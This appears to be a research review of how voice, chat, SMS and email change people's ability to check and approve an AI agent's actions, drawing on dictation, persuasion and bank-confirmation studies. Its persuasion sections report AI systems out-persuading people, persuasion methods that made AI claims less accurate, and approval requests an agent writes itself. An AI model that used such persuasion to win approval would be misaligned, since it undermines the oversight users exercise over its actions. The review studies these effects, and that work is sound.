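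Participants in the earlier experiment heard a single voice with nothing on the screen. In the later one, 11% of participants commented that they disliked the curve or found it confusing, which could have lowered the ratings. Also, if the researchers divided the 218 people evenly among the eight versions, only about 27 read the paragraph, probably too few to rule out a difference like the earlier one. The later experiment therefore neither confirms nor refutes the earlier finding. Both experiments measured "trust" as the average of ratings for clarity, accuracy and usefulness, which is closer to an opinion of the message than to a willingness to be vulnerable.

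The evidence on decisions has weaknesses too. The two papers report the same test statistic for this result, probably because of a copying error in one of them, so the result deserves less confidence than two separate confirmations would. The stakes were also tiny, because the $3,000 penalty cost a participant only 15 cents.

### Catching errors by ear

Everyone in the forecasting task received correct information, but supervising an agent also means noticing when what it says is wrong. The best evidence on that comes from dictation. In *Identifying speech input errors through audio-only interaction* (Hong and Findlater, 2018), people listened to a synthetic voice reading back a speech recogniser's transcript of dictated text and missed more than half of the recogniser's errors.

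A traveller reading on a screen can go straight to the date and check it again after reading the price. A traveller listening to a voice agent hears everything in order at the agent's pace, and has to rely on memory for the date by the time the agent reaches the refund conditions. Some errors are also harder to hear than to see. "Six fifteen" and "six fifty" look quite different as 6:15 and 6:50, but a traveller who expects the first may well hear it when the agent says the second.

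Speech recognisers also tend to make errors that are easy to overlook. *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* compared people with two recognisers, Whisper and TurboScribe, on Arabic speech in noise. People mostly left out words they couldn't make out, whereas the recognisers more often put in something plausible but wrong. A plausible wrong word is harder to notice than a gap in the sentence.

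In online follow-up experiments, Hong and Findlater found that people caught more errors when the voice paused between words and fewer when it spoke at 300 words a minute. Playing the text again did not help, perhaps because someone who has heard a wrong word as the right one may do so again. Repetition is more useful to people who know they have missed something. One participant in *MapIO*, a study of a tactile map with a talking assistant, appreciated it for that reason. A phone agent's offer to repeat an itinerary therefore helps a traveller who was distracted by a station announcement, but probably not one who misheard the departure time without realising it.

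In *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, Nowrin and Vertanen (2025) tried changing the voice only where an error was likely. Speech recognisers give each transcript a confidence score, which estimates how likely it is to be right. Forty-eight people recorded short sentences, heard each transcript read back once, and said whether it matched what they had said. The program used four ways of reading transcripts back.

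| How the program read the transcript | Correct judgments | Average time to listen and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal speed (200 words a minute) | 80% | 4.5 seconds |
| Always slow (140 words a minute) | 76% | 5.4 seconds |
| Slow only when confidence was low | 85% | 4.9 seconds |
| A beep when confidence was low, then normal speed | 79% | 5.4 seconds |

Only the difference between 85% and 76% was statistically significant. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that selective slowing beats slowing everything down, but its five-point advantage over normal speed could be due to chance.

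These percentages overstate how well participants caught errors, because they include sentences that the recogniser got right and participants correctly accepted. When participants had to locate the errors, they found 49% of them. They found 62% of missing words and 49% of wrong ones, but only 2% of added ones. A single added "not" reverses the meaning of a fare condition. Yet 94% of participants agreed that errors were easy to identify at normal speed, so people may not realise how many they miss.

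Checking an agent's booking may be harder or easier than checking dictation. It may be harder because Nowrin and Vertanen's participants knew exactly which sentence they were listening for, whereas a traveller may have only a rough idea of when they want to leave. It may be easier because a traveller has more reason to notice a wrong date than a participant has to notice a stray "really". The experiment had no group that read the transcripts, so it can't show how many more errors people would catch by reading. Still, the 40% chance of catching a mistake in a spoken read-back, invented for the rebooking example, is not far from what these studies measured.

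Selective slowing would help only when an agent has some sign that it made a mistake. In the pilot that Nowrin and Vertanen used to set their threshold, low confidence flagged about 85% of the transcripts with errors and about 25% of the correct ones. A slower read-back might expose a misheard "Saturday". But if the agent heard the request correctly and then picked the wrong Saturday from the airline's calendar, the recogniser's confidence would be high and the voice would not slow down.

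### Conversations with AI assistants

In a conversation, unlike a forecast or a read-back, a user can question an answer and the assistant can explain it. In a controlled experiment by Tessitore and colleagues, people used ChatGPT by text or by speech for story-based tasks that called for careful reasoning, then answered nine questions. Those who used speech reported greater general trust in technological systems (p = .019, d = 0.59). The two groups did not differ significantly in how truthful they thought ChatGPT was, how much they doubted its accuracy, or how useful and easy to use they found it.

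The one positive result is weak evidence. If the nine questions were independent, at least one would reach p = .019 by chance about 16% of the time. The result also concerns opinions of technology in general, and it would be odd for speaking to ChatGPT to change those but not opinions of ChatGPT itself.

The null results don't settle much either. If the study compared two equal groups, it had about 65 participants, judging by its figures, which is too few to detect effects as small as the one in *Believing Anthropomorphism*. Tessitore and colleagues conclude that trust depends less on the channel than on qualities such as accuracy and coherence. That may be true, but a comparison of channels can't show it unless the quality of the answers also varies.

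Shi and Xue (2026) studied calibration directly in *Voice Modality, Engagement, and Trust Calibration in Human-AI Co-Creation*, a pilot study in which people worked with an AI by voice or by text on tasks with rules to follow. Voice significantly lowered the quality of what they produced. Shi and Xue also report a wider "trust calibration gap" with voice, and a smaller effect among people who knew the subject well. Both of these results were in the direction the researchers expected, but they could be due to chance.

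They propose that speaking feels so easy that it removes the effort that normally makes people think, but still leaves them feeling that they have thought. This fits the overconfident listeners in the salting experiment, but the pilot doesn't establish it. A calibration gap can also widen without any increase in trust, if people trust an AI equally by voice and by text but the work is worse by voice. To show whether a wider gap comes from higher trust or worse work, the full study would need to report trust and quality separately as well as the gap between them.

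### What else changes when the voice does

Voice assistants and text assistants usually differ in more than the voice. Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) are unusually open about this in *AI Conversational Interviewing*. They had an AI interview 571 people in Germany about migration policy, and randomly assigned each person to a spoken interview, a typed one or a choice between the two.

The typed interviews ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and the spoken ones on its GPT Realtime model, with somewhat different instructions. The two sides took turns in the typed interviews, but either could interrupt the other in the spoken ones. People who typed watched the conversation appear on the screen, while people who spoke saw a sound wave and a button for ending the call. The comparisons are therefore between two systems as deployed, and Wuttke and colleagues warn against reading them as the effect of modality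 alone.

Their trial runs show how much such details can matter. Some people who tried an early spoken version felt the interviewer cut in while they were still thinking, so the team changed its timing. Without that change, the main study might have made speech look worse because of a timing setting. When the team tried GPT-5 with the instructions it had written for GPT-4o, the interviewer lost focus and asked far too many questions. Changing the model can evidently alter a conversation a great deal even when the channel stays the same.

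The number of people who finished also varied between conditions, and the favourable ratings came from people who finished. If people who hated talking to a machine hung up early, their ratings would be missing and the spoken interview would look better than it was.

Other comparisons have the same problem to different degrees. Fang and colleagues gave the voice versions of ChatGPT different instructions from the text version. Stokes and colleagues slowed the numbers and hedging words in their recordings to about two-thirds of normal speed to convey uncertainty, and the printed paragraph had no equivalent. Their listeners also spent 51 seconds on each decision, compared with 36 for readers, mostly because the recording lasted about 30 seconds. *Believing Anthropomorphism* is the best controlled of these experiments because only the voice differed between its two groups, but the people who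 heard the voice also had the text.

That experiment compared text alone with text and voice together, which shows what the voice adds to belief. Adding a third group that only heard the answers, and comparing it with the group that had both, would show what people lose when they can't reread. Researchers would also need to plant some errors and count how many people caught them, because asking people whether they would check an answer doesn't show whether they can.

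An airline choosing between a phone agent and a chat agent might reasonably prefer to compare whole systems, since that is what it has to buy. But the result would hold only for the versions tested, so the airline would need to test again when the model or its settings changed.

### How blind users check spoken answers

Sighted people can usually move from a call to a screen when the details matter. For a blind person who doesn't read braille, speech may be the only practical way to get an answer. Texts and emails also reach them as speech, read aloud by screen reader software. The channel still makes a difference, because a screen reader can go back a line or spell out a word, while on a call they have to ask the agent to do it.

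Practice at listening to synthetic voices doesn't solve the problem of missed errors. *Reviewing Speech Input with Audio* (Hong, Vaing and colleagues, 2020) compared 12 blind and 12 sighted people on dictated text. The researchers expected the blind participants to catch more errors because they had more of this practice. But the blind participants found only 40% of the recogniser's errors, which was not significantly different from the sighted group, though with groups this small only a large difference would have shown up. The blind participants were also more worried about such errors. Sharp hearing doesn't seem to be enough either. Blind listeners coped best with noise in the Arabic study, but hearing a word clearly doesn't help when the wrong word sounds the same.

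Blind people therefore check answers in other ways. Liu, Dua and colleagues (2026), in *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can*, list several from earlier research: testing the machine on something they already know, using another sense, asking a sighted person, or running a second device. These checks take time or someone else's help, and by then the spoken answer can no longer be heard.

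Liu and colleagues built a system that lets people get an answer from a conversational assistant and check it by touch on the same laptop. The trackpad serves as a map. When a finger reaches a building, the trackpad vibrates and a voice says the building's name. The user can then ask the assistant about the building. Fourteen blind or low-vision people tried the system, and eight used touch to check something the assistant had told them. One, told that a market lay to the east, swept a finger east until the voice named the market. Ten participants asked the assistant about something they had found by touch.

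This is real checking, because the finger might have found no market. But the assistant worked largely from the same map data that produced the vibrations, so touch can reveal when the assistant has misread the map but not when the map itself is wrong. A traveller has the same problem if an agent enters the wrong date and then sends a neat summary generated from that entry. The airline's own confirmation would be a better check.

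Participants' own memory was a more independent check on the answers. Five participants got an answer that conflicted with what they had felt on the map or knew from experience, and four of them stuck to their own view. One had eaten at a restaurant and rejected the assistant's claim that it was vegan. Another knew a shop that the assistant said was online only. But one of the four was mistaken, because they had misread a correct direction from the assistant.

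The participant who knew about the shop kept trusting the assistant and compared the mistake to an occasional glitch in Google Maps. Another said, "I didn't even consider if I trusted it or not." People can evidently find an error without lowering their trust, or use an assistant without forming a view of its reliability. A third participant began to calibrate their trust. After finding that the map matched a familiar place, they asked whether they could count on it for an unfamiliar one. That depends on the type of question. When the researchers tested the assistant beforehand, it answered 83% of 393 questions correctly overall, but at least 95% of those about distance and direction from the user's finger.

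Long answers make all of this harder. *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 blind people using Be My AI, an app that describes photographs, first in the lab and then for ten days in their daily lives. The descriptions were typically ten times as long as the participants' questions. Participants wanted to adjust the amount of detail to how rushed they were, and they wanted a way to verify the descriptions when the stakes were high.

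A phone agent could give the date and price first and the rest on request. It could also send a text during the call, which would let a blind traveller with a screen reader check the departure time digit by digit before agreeing.

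## Persuasion by message, by chat and by voice

An agent that searches for Saturday flights will usually recommend one and may give reasons. If the traveller is more likely to accept it on a call than by text, the channel has influenced the booking, even if the traveller understood every word. Being persuaded isn't a mistake if the agent is right, but persuasion weakens oversight when people accept bad recommendations as readily as good ones. The experiments on this subject mostly measured how many people were persuaded rather than whether they were right to be.

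### Attention to the speaker

In 1983, Chaiken and Eagly gave people a persuasive message in print, on audiotape or on videotape, from either a likable or an unlikable communicator. *Vividness, Social Presence, and Persuasion* (Skalski and Tamborini, 2005) reports that the likable communicator was more persuasive on tape than in print, while the unlikable one was more persuasive in print. Chaiken and Eagly concluded that a voice or a face makes the communicator more salient, so the audience judges the message more by who is speaking and less by the arguments. They did not measure salience directly.

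If this is right, a voice strengthens whatever opinion the listener already has of the speaker, so its effect on persuasion varies. A phone call would make an agent more persuasive if the traveller likes it, and less persuasive if it botched a hotel booking last month.

The persuasive effect of a voice without a face is less clear. Skalski and Tamborini group audio with video in their summary of the 1983 results, but Stiff and Mongeau group it with print in their 2016 textbook chapter, *Characteristics of Persuasive Settings*. The two accounts therefore lead to different predictions for a phone call.

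Skalski and Tamborini ran their own version with 152 students and a speech of about 700 words in favour of changing the university's calendar. Students first read an interview in which the speaker either praised or criticised their university. They then read the speech or watched it on a 10-, 20- or 50-inch screen. More vivid formats drew more attention to the speaker, but this didn't always help him. Students who had read the favourable interview rated him 9.9 out of 15 for being "pleasing" when they read his speech and 7.5 when they watched him on the 50-inch screen. One student complained about the bags under his eyes. These figures are rough because there were only 19 students in each version. An agent's voice could presumably irritate people in the same way.

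The difficulty of the message matters too. Stiff and Mongeau describe a 1976 experiment in which Chaiken and Eagly wrote an easy and a difficult version of the same message. People understood the easy version equally well in every format, and video was the most persuasive. They understood the difficult version best in writing, and also found it most persuasive that way. A simple recommendation such as "Take the 9:15" might therefore work best aloud, and the case for a non-refundable fare with a free date change by email. Stiff and Mongeau conclude from the wider literature that no format is more persuasive overall.

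### Screen size and kinds of trust

The same message can also persuade people differently on different phones. Kim and Sundar (2016), in *Mobile Persuasion*, compared Android phones with 3.7-inch and 5.3-inch screens. According to Penn State's *Bigger smartphone screens can change a customer's buying intentions*, 120 undergraduates in Korea each used one of the phones to look up a bus timetable on a website that first showed them a video or text advertisement. They then answered questions about how they had processed the information, how much they trusted it and whether they intended to buy.

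Kim and Sundar distinguished affective trust (how people feel about something) from cognitive trust (what they think about it). Video on the larger screen tended to produce affective trust, while text on the smaller screen produced more cognitive trust. Affective trust had more influence on the intention to buy, although the researchers had expected cognitive trust to go with it. In their account, a large screen and video encourage people to rely on quick impressions, which leads to affective trust and then to buying.

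The middle links of that chain are less certain than its ends because they rest on correlations. The researchers controlled the screen and the advertisement, but not how carefully participants thought or how much they trusted. Participants also didn't buy anything, and most phones now have larger screens than either of the two tested. The distinction is still useful for studies of agents, because a plain SMS and a WhatsApp message with a video could get the same average trust score even if people trusted the SMS after careful thought and the video because of a warm feeling.

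### Recommendations people hear and recommendations they read

*The Effect of Auditory and Visual Recommendations on Choice* (Mariadassou, Bechler and Levav, 2023) provides the best evidence that hearing a recommendation changes what people choose. In five online experiments with 6,103 adults, people were more likely to follow recommendations they heard than ones they read. This was true for human and automated voices, and for hypothetical and real choices.

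*Recommendation Modality Affects Choice*, an earlier poster by the same team, gives more detail. In one experiment, 778 people chose between two word games, one of which came with a recommendation, and then had to complete the game they had chosen. Those who heard the recommendation in an automated voice followed it more often than those who read it. The poster gives a coefficient of 0.382. If this comes from a logistic regression with the usual coding, hearing the recommendation multiplied the odds of following it by

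e^0.382 ≈ 1.47

So if half the readers chose the recommended game, about 59% of the listeners would.

In another experiment on the poster, 724 people chose products after a spoken, handwritten or typed recommendation. They followed the spoken recommendation more than the handwritten one, even though they judged the source of the handwritten one to be more human. This counts against the explanation that a voice has this effect because it seems human.

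Mariadassou and colleagues think people follow spoken recommendations more often than written ones partly because spoken words don't last, and information that is about to disappear creates a sense of urgency. *Effective Recommendations Are Better Heard Than Seen* (Reese, 2023), an account from Stanford's business school, describes how the researchers tested this. They showed a written recommendation one word at a time, with each word vanishing soon after it appeared. People followed it as often as they followed the audio.

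People may say yes during a call just because they want to settle the matter while they still remember the information. This explanation for a channel effect differs from the two considered so far, which were that people trust the agent more or find checking harder. If it is right, a text sent during the call could also reduce the pressure to say yes, although nobody seems to have tested that.

In another experiment on the poster, 592 people heard or read headlines about bad events in various places. Listeners found the places less appealing to visit than readers did, though the difference was only modestly significant (p = .029), and they believed the headlines no more than readers did. *Believing Anthropomorphism* found that a voice raised perceived accuracy slightly, so the evidence on belief is mixed.

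Reese notes that the overall effect was small and that the messages were short and simple. The products included brownies, blenders and beer, and people chose soon after getting the recommendation. That timing resembles a call in which an agent names a flight and waits for an answer, but a $400 ticket gives people more reason to stop and think than a choice of word game does.

*Not-so Easy Listening* offers a different reason for the same pattern. In fifteen experiments on shopping by voice, people found spoken options harder to compare than written ones because comparing them put more load on working memory. They were more likely to choose the recommended item, but also more likely to put off choosing. A traveller who hears three flights read out might therefore accept the one the agent recommends or say "I'll decide later". An airline that counted only completed bookings could miss the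 people who put off deciding, and could conclude that the agent had persuaded customers who had just found the flights hard to compare.

### When voice did not persuade more

*How Social Cues in Virtual Assistants Influence Concerns and Persuasion* (Voorveld and Araujo, 2020) seems at first to contradict all this. Its 180 participants imagined cooking for eight friends and asking a virtual assistant which chocolate to buy. The assistant recommended an invented brand through a smart speaker, by voice on a phone or as text on a phone. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to follow the recommendation.

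| How the recommendation arrived | Likelihood of following it | Awareness that it was an attempt to persuade | Worry about security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text on a phone | 4.63 | 5.57 | 4.66 |
| Voice on a phone | 4.47 | 5.08 | 4.37 |
| Voice from a smart speaker | 3.97 | 5.35 | 5.14 |

Text did clearly better than the smart speaker (p = .029), but not clearly better than voice on a phone. The two phone versions differed by 0.16 points in favour of text. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported standard errors, runs from about 0.6 in favour of text to 0.3 in favour of voice. Voice could have an advantage of a fifth of a standard deviation and still fit these data, so they don't conflict much with the experiments on real choices. The smart speaker may have done poorly because it was novel or because people worried about security, and neither necessarily applies to a phone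 call.

Readers were also more aware that the assistant was trying to persuade them than people who heard the voice on a phone, but they were no less willing to follow its advice. Warning travellers that an agent's recommendation is sponsored might therefore do little to protect them. Giving the assistant the name Charlie improved people's opinion of the brand and made them less worried about their freedom of choice, so a detail as simple as a name can matter as much as the format.

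The quality of the voice may explain some of the remaining disagreement. *Is voice really persuasive?* (Ischen, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) compared assistants that used voice, text or both, and concluded that voice alone may not be enough to make an assistant seem human. Voorveld, Panteli and colleagues (2024) adjusted the intonation of a synthetic voice to fit what the user already knew. That voice was more persuasive than text, apparently because people found it more human-like and personal. Current voice agents have much better intonation than those of 2020, so the older null results may understate how persuasive they are now.

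In five experiments, *A Voice Inside My Head* (2022) found that people felt closer to someone they heard through headphones than through loudspeakers, and were more persuaded. The paper attributes this to headphones making the voice seem to come from inside the listener's head. A traveller who takes an agent's call with earbuds could therefore be more inclined to agree than one who takes the same call on speakerphone.

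### One message or a conversation

SMS and email suit a single message that makes the whole case, whereas WhatsApp and phone calls suit a conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, compared a single message with a conversation as part of three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, then either discussed it with an AI that was trying to change their minds or read a 200-word message written by the same model, and then rated the statement again.

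Conversation was more persuasive by 2.94 percentage points with GPT-4o and 3.60 points with GPT-4.5. Hackenburg and colleagues give these as increases of 41% and 52% over the written message, which means the message itself moved opinions by about

2.94 / 0.41 ≈ 7.2 points with GPT-4o, and 3.60 / 0.52 ≈ 6.9 points with GPT-4.5

Being able to reply made conversations more persuasive, but the 200-word message alone had roughly two-thirds of a conversation's effect.

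Some of the difference may come from the number of claims the AI made. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average, far longer than it takes to read 200 words, so the AI had room to make more of them. In tests by Hackenburg and colleagues, rhetorical strategies that produced more checkable claims were generally more persuasive.

A study from Caltech and other universities came closer to separating the effect of conversation from that of content. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) gave 5,432 US registered voters AI-written material shortly before the 2024 presidential election. The aim was to prepare them for false rumours about voter fraud or voter rolls before they read articles spreading those rumours. Some people read the material as an article and others discussed it with a chatbot, but both groups got the same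 main information. Control groups got neutral material in the same two formats.

The article reduced belief in the rumours about as much as the chatbot did. On the broader question of trust in elections, the chatbot's estimated effect was larger. The comparison is imprecise, because the researchers assigned only 10% of people to articles. For a given sample, precision depends on p(1 − p), where p is the share in one group, so this split was worth

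(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 36%

of an even one. In effect, the study compared formats with about 1,960 people instead of 5,432. It could have detected a large advantage for conversation but might easily have missed a small one.

The two studies suggest that a conversation persuades people largely because it gives them more information, or more relevant information, and less because they are taking turns with a machine. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove this. For example, the UK experiments were about political opinions, while the Caltech study focused mainly on belief in specific factual claims.

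Message length matters even within a conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), an unrestricted AI wrote replies averaging 294 words and changed people's opinions more than champion debaters did. When the researchers limited it to about 51 words per reply and made it wait about 90 seconds before answering, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points and it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. Fifty-one words would fill about two standard SMS messages, while 294 would fill around a dozen but fit easily into one WhatsApp message. SMS might therefore make an agent somewhat less persuasive, though the experiment doesn't separate the effect of shorter replies from that of the delay.

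That restraint could be useful. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the training and prompting methods that made AI more persuasive also made its claims less accurate. A traveller who asks an agent to justify its choice of flight may get a longer, more convincing answer that gives no better reason to accept the flight.

These experiments also paid people for their attention. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested a chatbot that tried over eight weeks to work arguments about universal basic income into people's ordinary conversations. This had little effect on their views. In a survey of 1,406 people, a single open conversation on the subject moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. An agent that drops hints while doing other work may therefore have far less influence than one that stops and makes its case. An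 agent does the second when it sends an approval request, which arrives when the user has to decide.

### Arguing with an AI by voice

Few researchers have had people argue aloud with a current AI. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how beliefs change during a conversation, included an audio group of 24 people. GPT-5 argued against whatever position each participant leaned towards, on propositions such as "Social media are making people stupid", and participants rated their belief again after each of its four turns. Those in the audio group could speak to the AI, heard its replies in a synthetic voice and saw a live transcript.

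The beliefs of participants who spoke with the AI moved significantly more than those of a control group who talked with it about something unrelated (p = .002). A group of 32 who typed also moved more than the controls (p < .001). Moore and colleagues did not test the two groups against each other, and the smaller p-value for typing does not show that text was more persuasive, because p-values also depend on each group's size and variability. Both comparisons used the same control group, which had only nine people.

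The design could not have ranked text and audio anyway. Moore and colleagues filled quotas for each condition instead of randomising people between the two formats, and they collected some of the groups at different times. They also paid $3.75 for an audio session and $2.50 for a text one. People who accept a longer, better-paid task that involves talking may differ from those who prefer to type, including in how easily they change their minds. Even with randomisation, groups of 24 and 32 would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were about three-quarters of a standard deviation or larger, which is far larger than most effects in this field. The audio group could also read everything, so the result is weak evidence about phone calls.

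The study shows that an AI can change people's minds in a spoken conversation with a transcript. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that most evaluations of AI persuasion use text. No large trial seems to have randomly assigned people to argue with the same AI by voice or by text, so the best evidence that voice is more persuasive comes from studies of one-line recommendations rather than conversations.

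### From changed opinions to granted permissions

Most of the research on conversation measured opinions, but oversight depends on what people allow an agent to do. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that whatever makes an agent more convincing also makes people more willing to approve its actions.

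Researchers had AI models try to persuade UK adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects including nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant going to a separate website, entering a name and email address, and agreeing to receive updates. The researchers counted only people who completed every step. Compared with people who discussed a neutral topic, those who talked to the persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one study and 19.7 points more likely in another.

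The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in one study, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the other. Filling the conversation with facts was among the best ways to change opinions about a petition, but it was the least effective of the eight strategies at getting people to sign.

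These correlations are between average effects, not between individuals, so they don't show that someone who came to support a petition was no more likely to sign it. They are also very uncertain. With 15 points, a correlation of 0.05 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight points, a correlation of 0.18 has one from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes any relationship harder to see. A moderate link between changing minds and prompting action could still exist, but the results do show that an improvement in one can't be inferred from an improvement in the other.

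Hackenburg and colleagues also found that opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who already did. Someone using an agent is usually more like the existing supporters. The traveller already wants to fly on Saturday, so the agent has little need to change an opinion and only has to get approval. Whatever prompts sympathetic people to act, such as a plan for the next step or a sense of urgency, may matter more in an approval message than the quality of the argument.

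If so, asking travellers how convincing they found the agent could miss most of a channel's effect on approvals. The word-game experiment, which measured a choice, may be a better guide to approvals than the much larger experiments on political opinions. But signing a petition takes little effort, as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge, and so does playing a word game. Donations involve real money, and in the comparison with expert humans, AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children by text as professional canvassers did. Even a donation, though, is a single payment of a known amount, and none of these experiments tested requests for anything like standing permission to rebook flights.

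## Text messages and email: what people check before confirming

Banks asked customers to approve payments by text message long before AI agents did. In experiments on these texts, as with the traveller's $400 flight, someone has already said what they want, a short message describes what is about to happen, and money moves if they confirm. The experiments involved no AI agents, so they measured how well people check a message, not how much they trust an agent.

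### How a text message confirms a transfer

The customer types an account number and an amount into the bank's website. The bank texts back the account number and amount it received, along with a one-time code. If the details are right, the customer types the code into the website and the bank makes the transfer; otherwise, the customer abandons the transfer.

The text guards against malicious software on the customer's computer, which can change the account number on its way to the bank while the screen still shows the right one. Because the text travels over the phone network, it shows the number the bank received. *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010) explains that the check works even on an infected computer, but only if the customer compares the numbers.

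Customers can enter the code from a bank's text message without checking the account number in it. The bank receives only the code, which is the same whether or not they checked. Schneier on Security's *Perverse Vulnerability from Interaction between 2-Factor Authentication and iOS AutoFill* quotes a distinction between log-in codes, which confirm who someone is, and payment codes, which should also confirm that the person intends this particular payment. A code copied without reading the payment details shows little more than that the customer has the phone.

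In 2018 Apple introduced a feature that finds the security code in an incoming text and offers to fill it in, which makes it easier to skip reading the message. *Security code AutoFill*, a post on Bentham's Gaze, a blog by security researchers at University College London, warned that customers could then approve a payment without seeing the amount or the payee. Apple soon added the amount to the suggestion but not the payee, according to the blog's *When Convenience Creates Risk* (2018), so customers who read only the suggestion could still have approved a payment of the right amount to the wrong account.

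People treat emailed codes in much the same way. In *Evaluation of Risk-based Re-Authentication Methods* (2020), which tested log-in codes, 88% of people who received and entered the code on the same computer copied and pasted it, as did 59% of those who did both on the same phone. When the code was in the subject line, they didn't have to open the email. Log-in emails contain no payment details, so the experiment doesn't measure how many errors people overlook.

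### How many altered payments people catch

The best-known test is by AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization*. They had 92 people make transfers at a simulated online bank, which sometimes texted back a different account number from the one entered. People missed the change 21% of the time when half the digits were different, and 61% of the time when only one digit in eight was different.

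Participants could reread these texts as often as they liked, but they caught a single wrong digit only 39% of the time, about the same as the 40% assumed for a spoken read-back in the rebooking example.

In *Exploring, Expanding and Evaluating Usable Security in Online Banking*, Kiljan (2017) repeated the one-digit test with email instead of SMS. Ten students received the payment details and a code by email, with instructions to compare them carefully with the web page. They approved 10 of the 33 altered payments and all 35 unaltered ones.

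In *Boosting usability for Protecting Online Banking Applications Against APTs*, Alhanahnah and Chadwick (2016) simulated a small device that plugs into a computer, displays each payment and has buttons to accept or decline it. One version also read the details aloud. They tried both versions with ten students, then ran a larger online experiment in which each person used only one version.

| Experiment | How people saw the details | What changed in the account number | Changes missed |
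|---|---|---|---|
| AlZomai and colleagues, 92 people | Text message | Half the digits | 21% |
| | Text message | One digit | 61% |
| Kiljan, 10 people | Email | One digit | 30% |
| Alhanahnah and Chadwick, 10 people | Display | One digit | 70% |
| | Display and speech | One digit | 40% |
| Alhanahnah and Chadwick, 413 valid entries online | Display | From one digit to many | 88% |
| | Display and speech | From one digit to many | 67% |

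This table doesn't show that people check email better than texts. Kiljan's students had instructions to compare the details, and the bank altered about half of their payments, so they had good reason to stay alert. The 30% figure is also imprecise. The 33 decisions came from only ten people, and even if all the decisions were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 17% to 47%.

The online figures probably overstate how careless people are. Alhanahnah and Chadwick discarded more than 80% of the 2,249 entries they received, mostly because people had not followed the instructions, and suspected that many of the rest came from people who accepted everything to get paid sooner. This behavior should have affected both versions about equally, so the advantage of adding speech is more believable than either percentage. The smaller experiment is weaker evidence for that advantage,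 because all ten students used the silent version first and may have improved with practice.

People with the speaking version could see the number as well as hear it, so they had two chances to notice a wrong digit, while the dictation users could only listen.

People may also become careful only after something goes wrong. Four of Kiljan's ten students caught every altered payment, and three of those four had seen one on their first attempt. Of the six who approved at least one altered payment, five had started with a genuine one. Kiljan suggests that catching an attack keeps people watchful, though with ten people the pattern could easily be chance. If it holds for agents, users who had seen a long run of correct bookings would be poorly prepared to notice the first wrong one.

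Skipping the check can be a deliberate choice. Kiljan asked seven experts to rate ways of approving payments. One expert, who used text confirmation in his own banking, said he didn't compare the details because the risk seemed too low to be worth his time. In the rule for when a check is worth making, he had a low estimate of p, the chance of an error.

### Designs that don't depend on careful reading

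Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang proposed that customers photograph the payment on the computer screen with their phone, and that software on the phone read the numbers and check them against the bank's text message. In a trial with 12 people, the software turned 49 of 60 photographs into usable text. Phone cameras have improved a great deal since, but the trial did not test whether customers would act on a warning that the numbers didn't match.

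Some German banks instead used a handheld device called Sm@rt TAN-plus, which Alhanahnah and Chadwick preferred to their own design. The customer types some of the payment details into the device, which calculates a code from them. If the bank has received a different account number, the code doesn't match and the payment stops. A careless customer may cause a genuine payment to fail, but is much less likely to approve a false one.

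An agent could borrow this idea by asking the traveller to text back the flight date instead of YES. But the traveller might just copy the date from the agent's message without checking it, so the agent would have to ask for the date before revealing the one it had chosen.

### Where the comparison with an agent breaks down

Approving an agent's action by text has the same basic weakness as approving a transfer with a texted code. The details and the means of approval arrive together, so people can approve without reading the details. Replying YES takes even less effort than copying a code. It can also be ambiguous, because a YES sent when two requests are waiting could apply to either, whereas a code belongs to one payment.

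In other ways, the agent's message may be easier to check. An account number means nothing to most people, so they have to compare it digit by digit, but a traveller with a wedding on Saturday the 14th may notice at once that a flight on the 21st is wrong.

But the bank's customers could compare the text with an exact number they had just typed. The traveller may only have asked for "Saturday, not too early", so there may be no single right answer, and they have to judge whether a 9:15 departure with a refund fee is what they wanted.

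The bank's text also doesn't depend on the computer it guards against, whereas an agent usually writes its own approval request. The airline's confirmation would be more like the bank's text, especially if the airline sent it before taking payment.

Because of these differences, the 61% figure does not predict how many wrong bookings travellers would approve. But the experiments give good reason to doubt that people will check a detail just because it is in a text message.

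### When an AI explains a suspicious text

An AI could also help people check messages. *Can You Walk Me Through It?* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) presents SmishX, which judges whether a text is a phishing attempt, meaning a message that impersonates a trusted organisation to get the reader to do something harmful. SmishX takes no other action on its users' behalf.

A text is often too short to judge from its words alone, so SmishX gathers evidence from outside it. It follows any link to its final destination, looks up the history of the website's address, takes a screenshot of the page and finds the real website of the organisation named in the text. The language model GPT-4o then assesses the evidence and writes up to four sentences giving a verdict, reasons and advice. SmishX judged 98.8% of 1,200 real messages correctly. Without the outside evidence, it correctly judged only about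 71% of the legitimate messages that contained links.

In the first user study, 125 people, two-fifths of them 65 or older, judged five phishing texts and five legitimate ones. They judged each text before and after reading the AI's explanation.

| | Correct before the explanation | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing texts | 83.0% | 97.1% |
| Legitimate texts | 59.4% | 88.5% |
| All texts | 71.2% | 92.8% |
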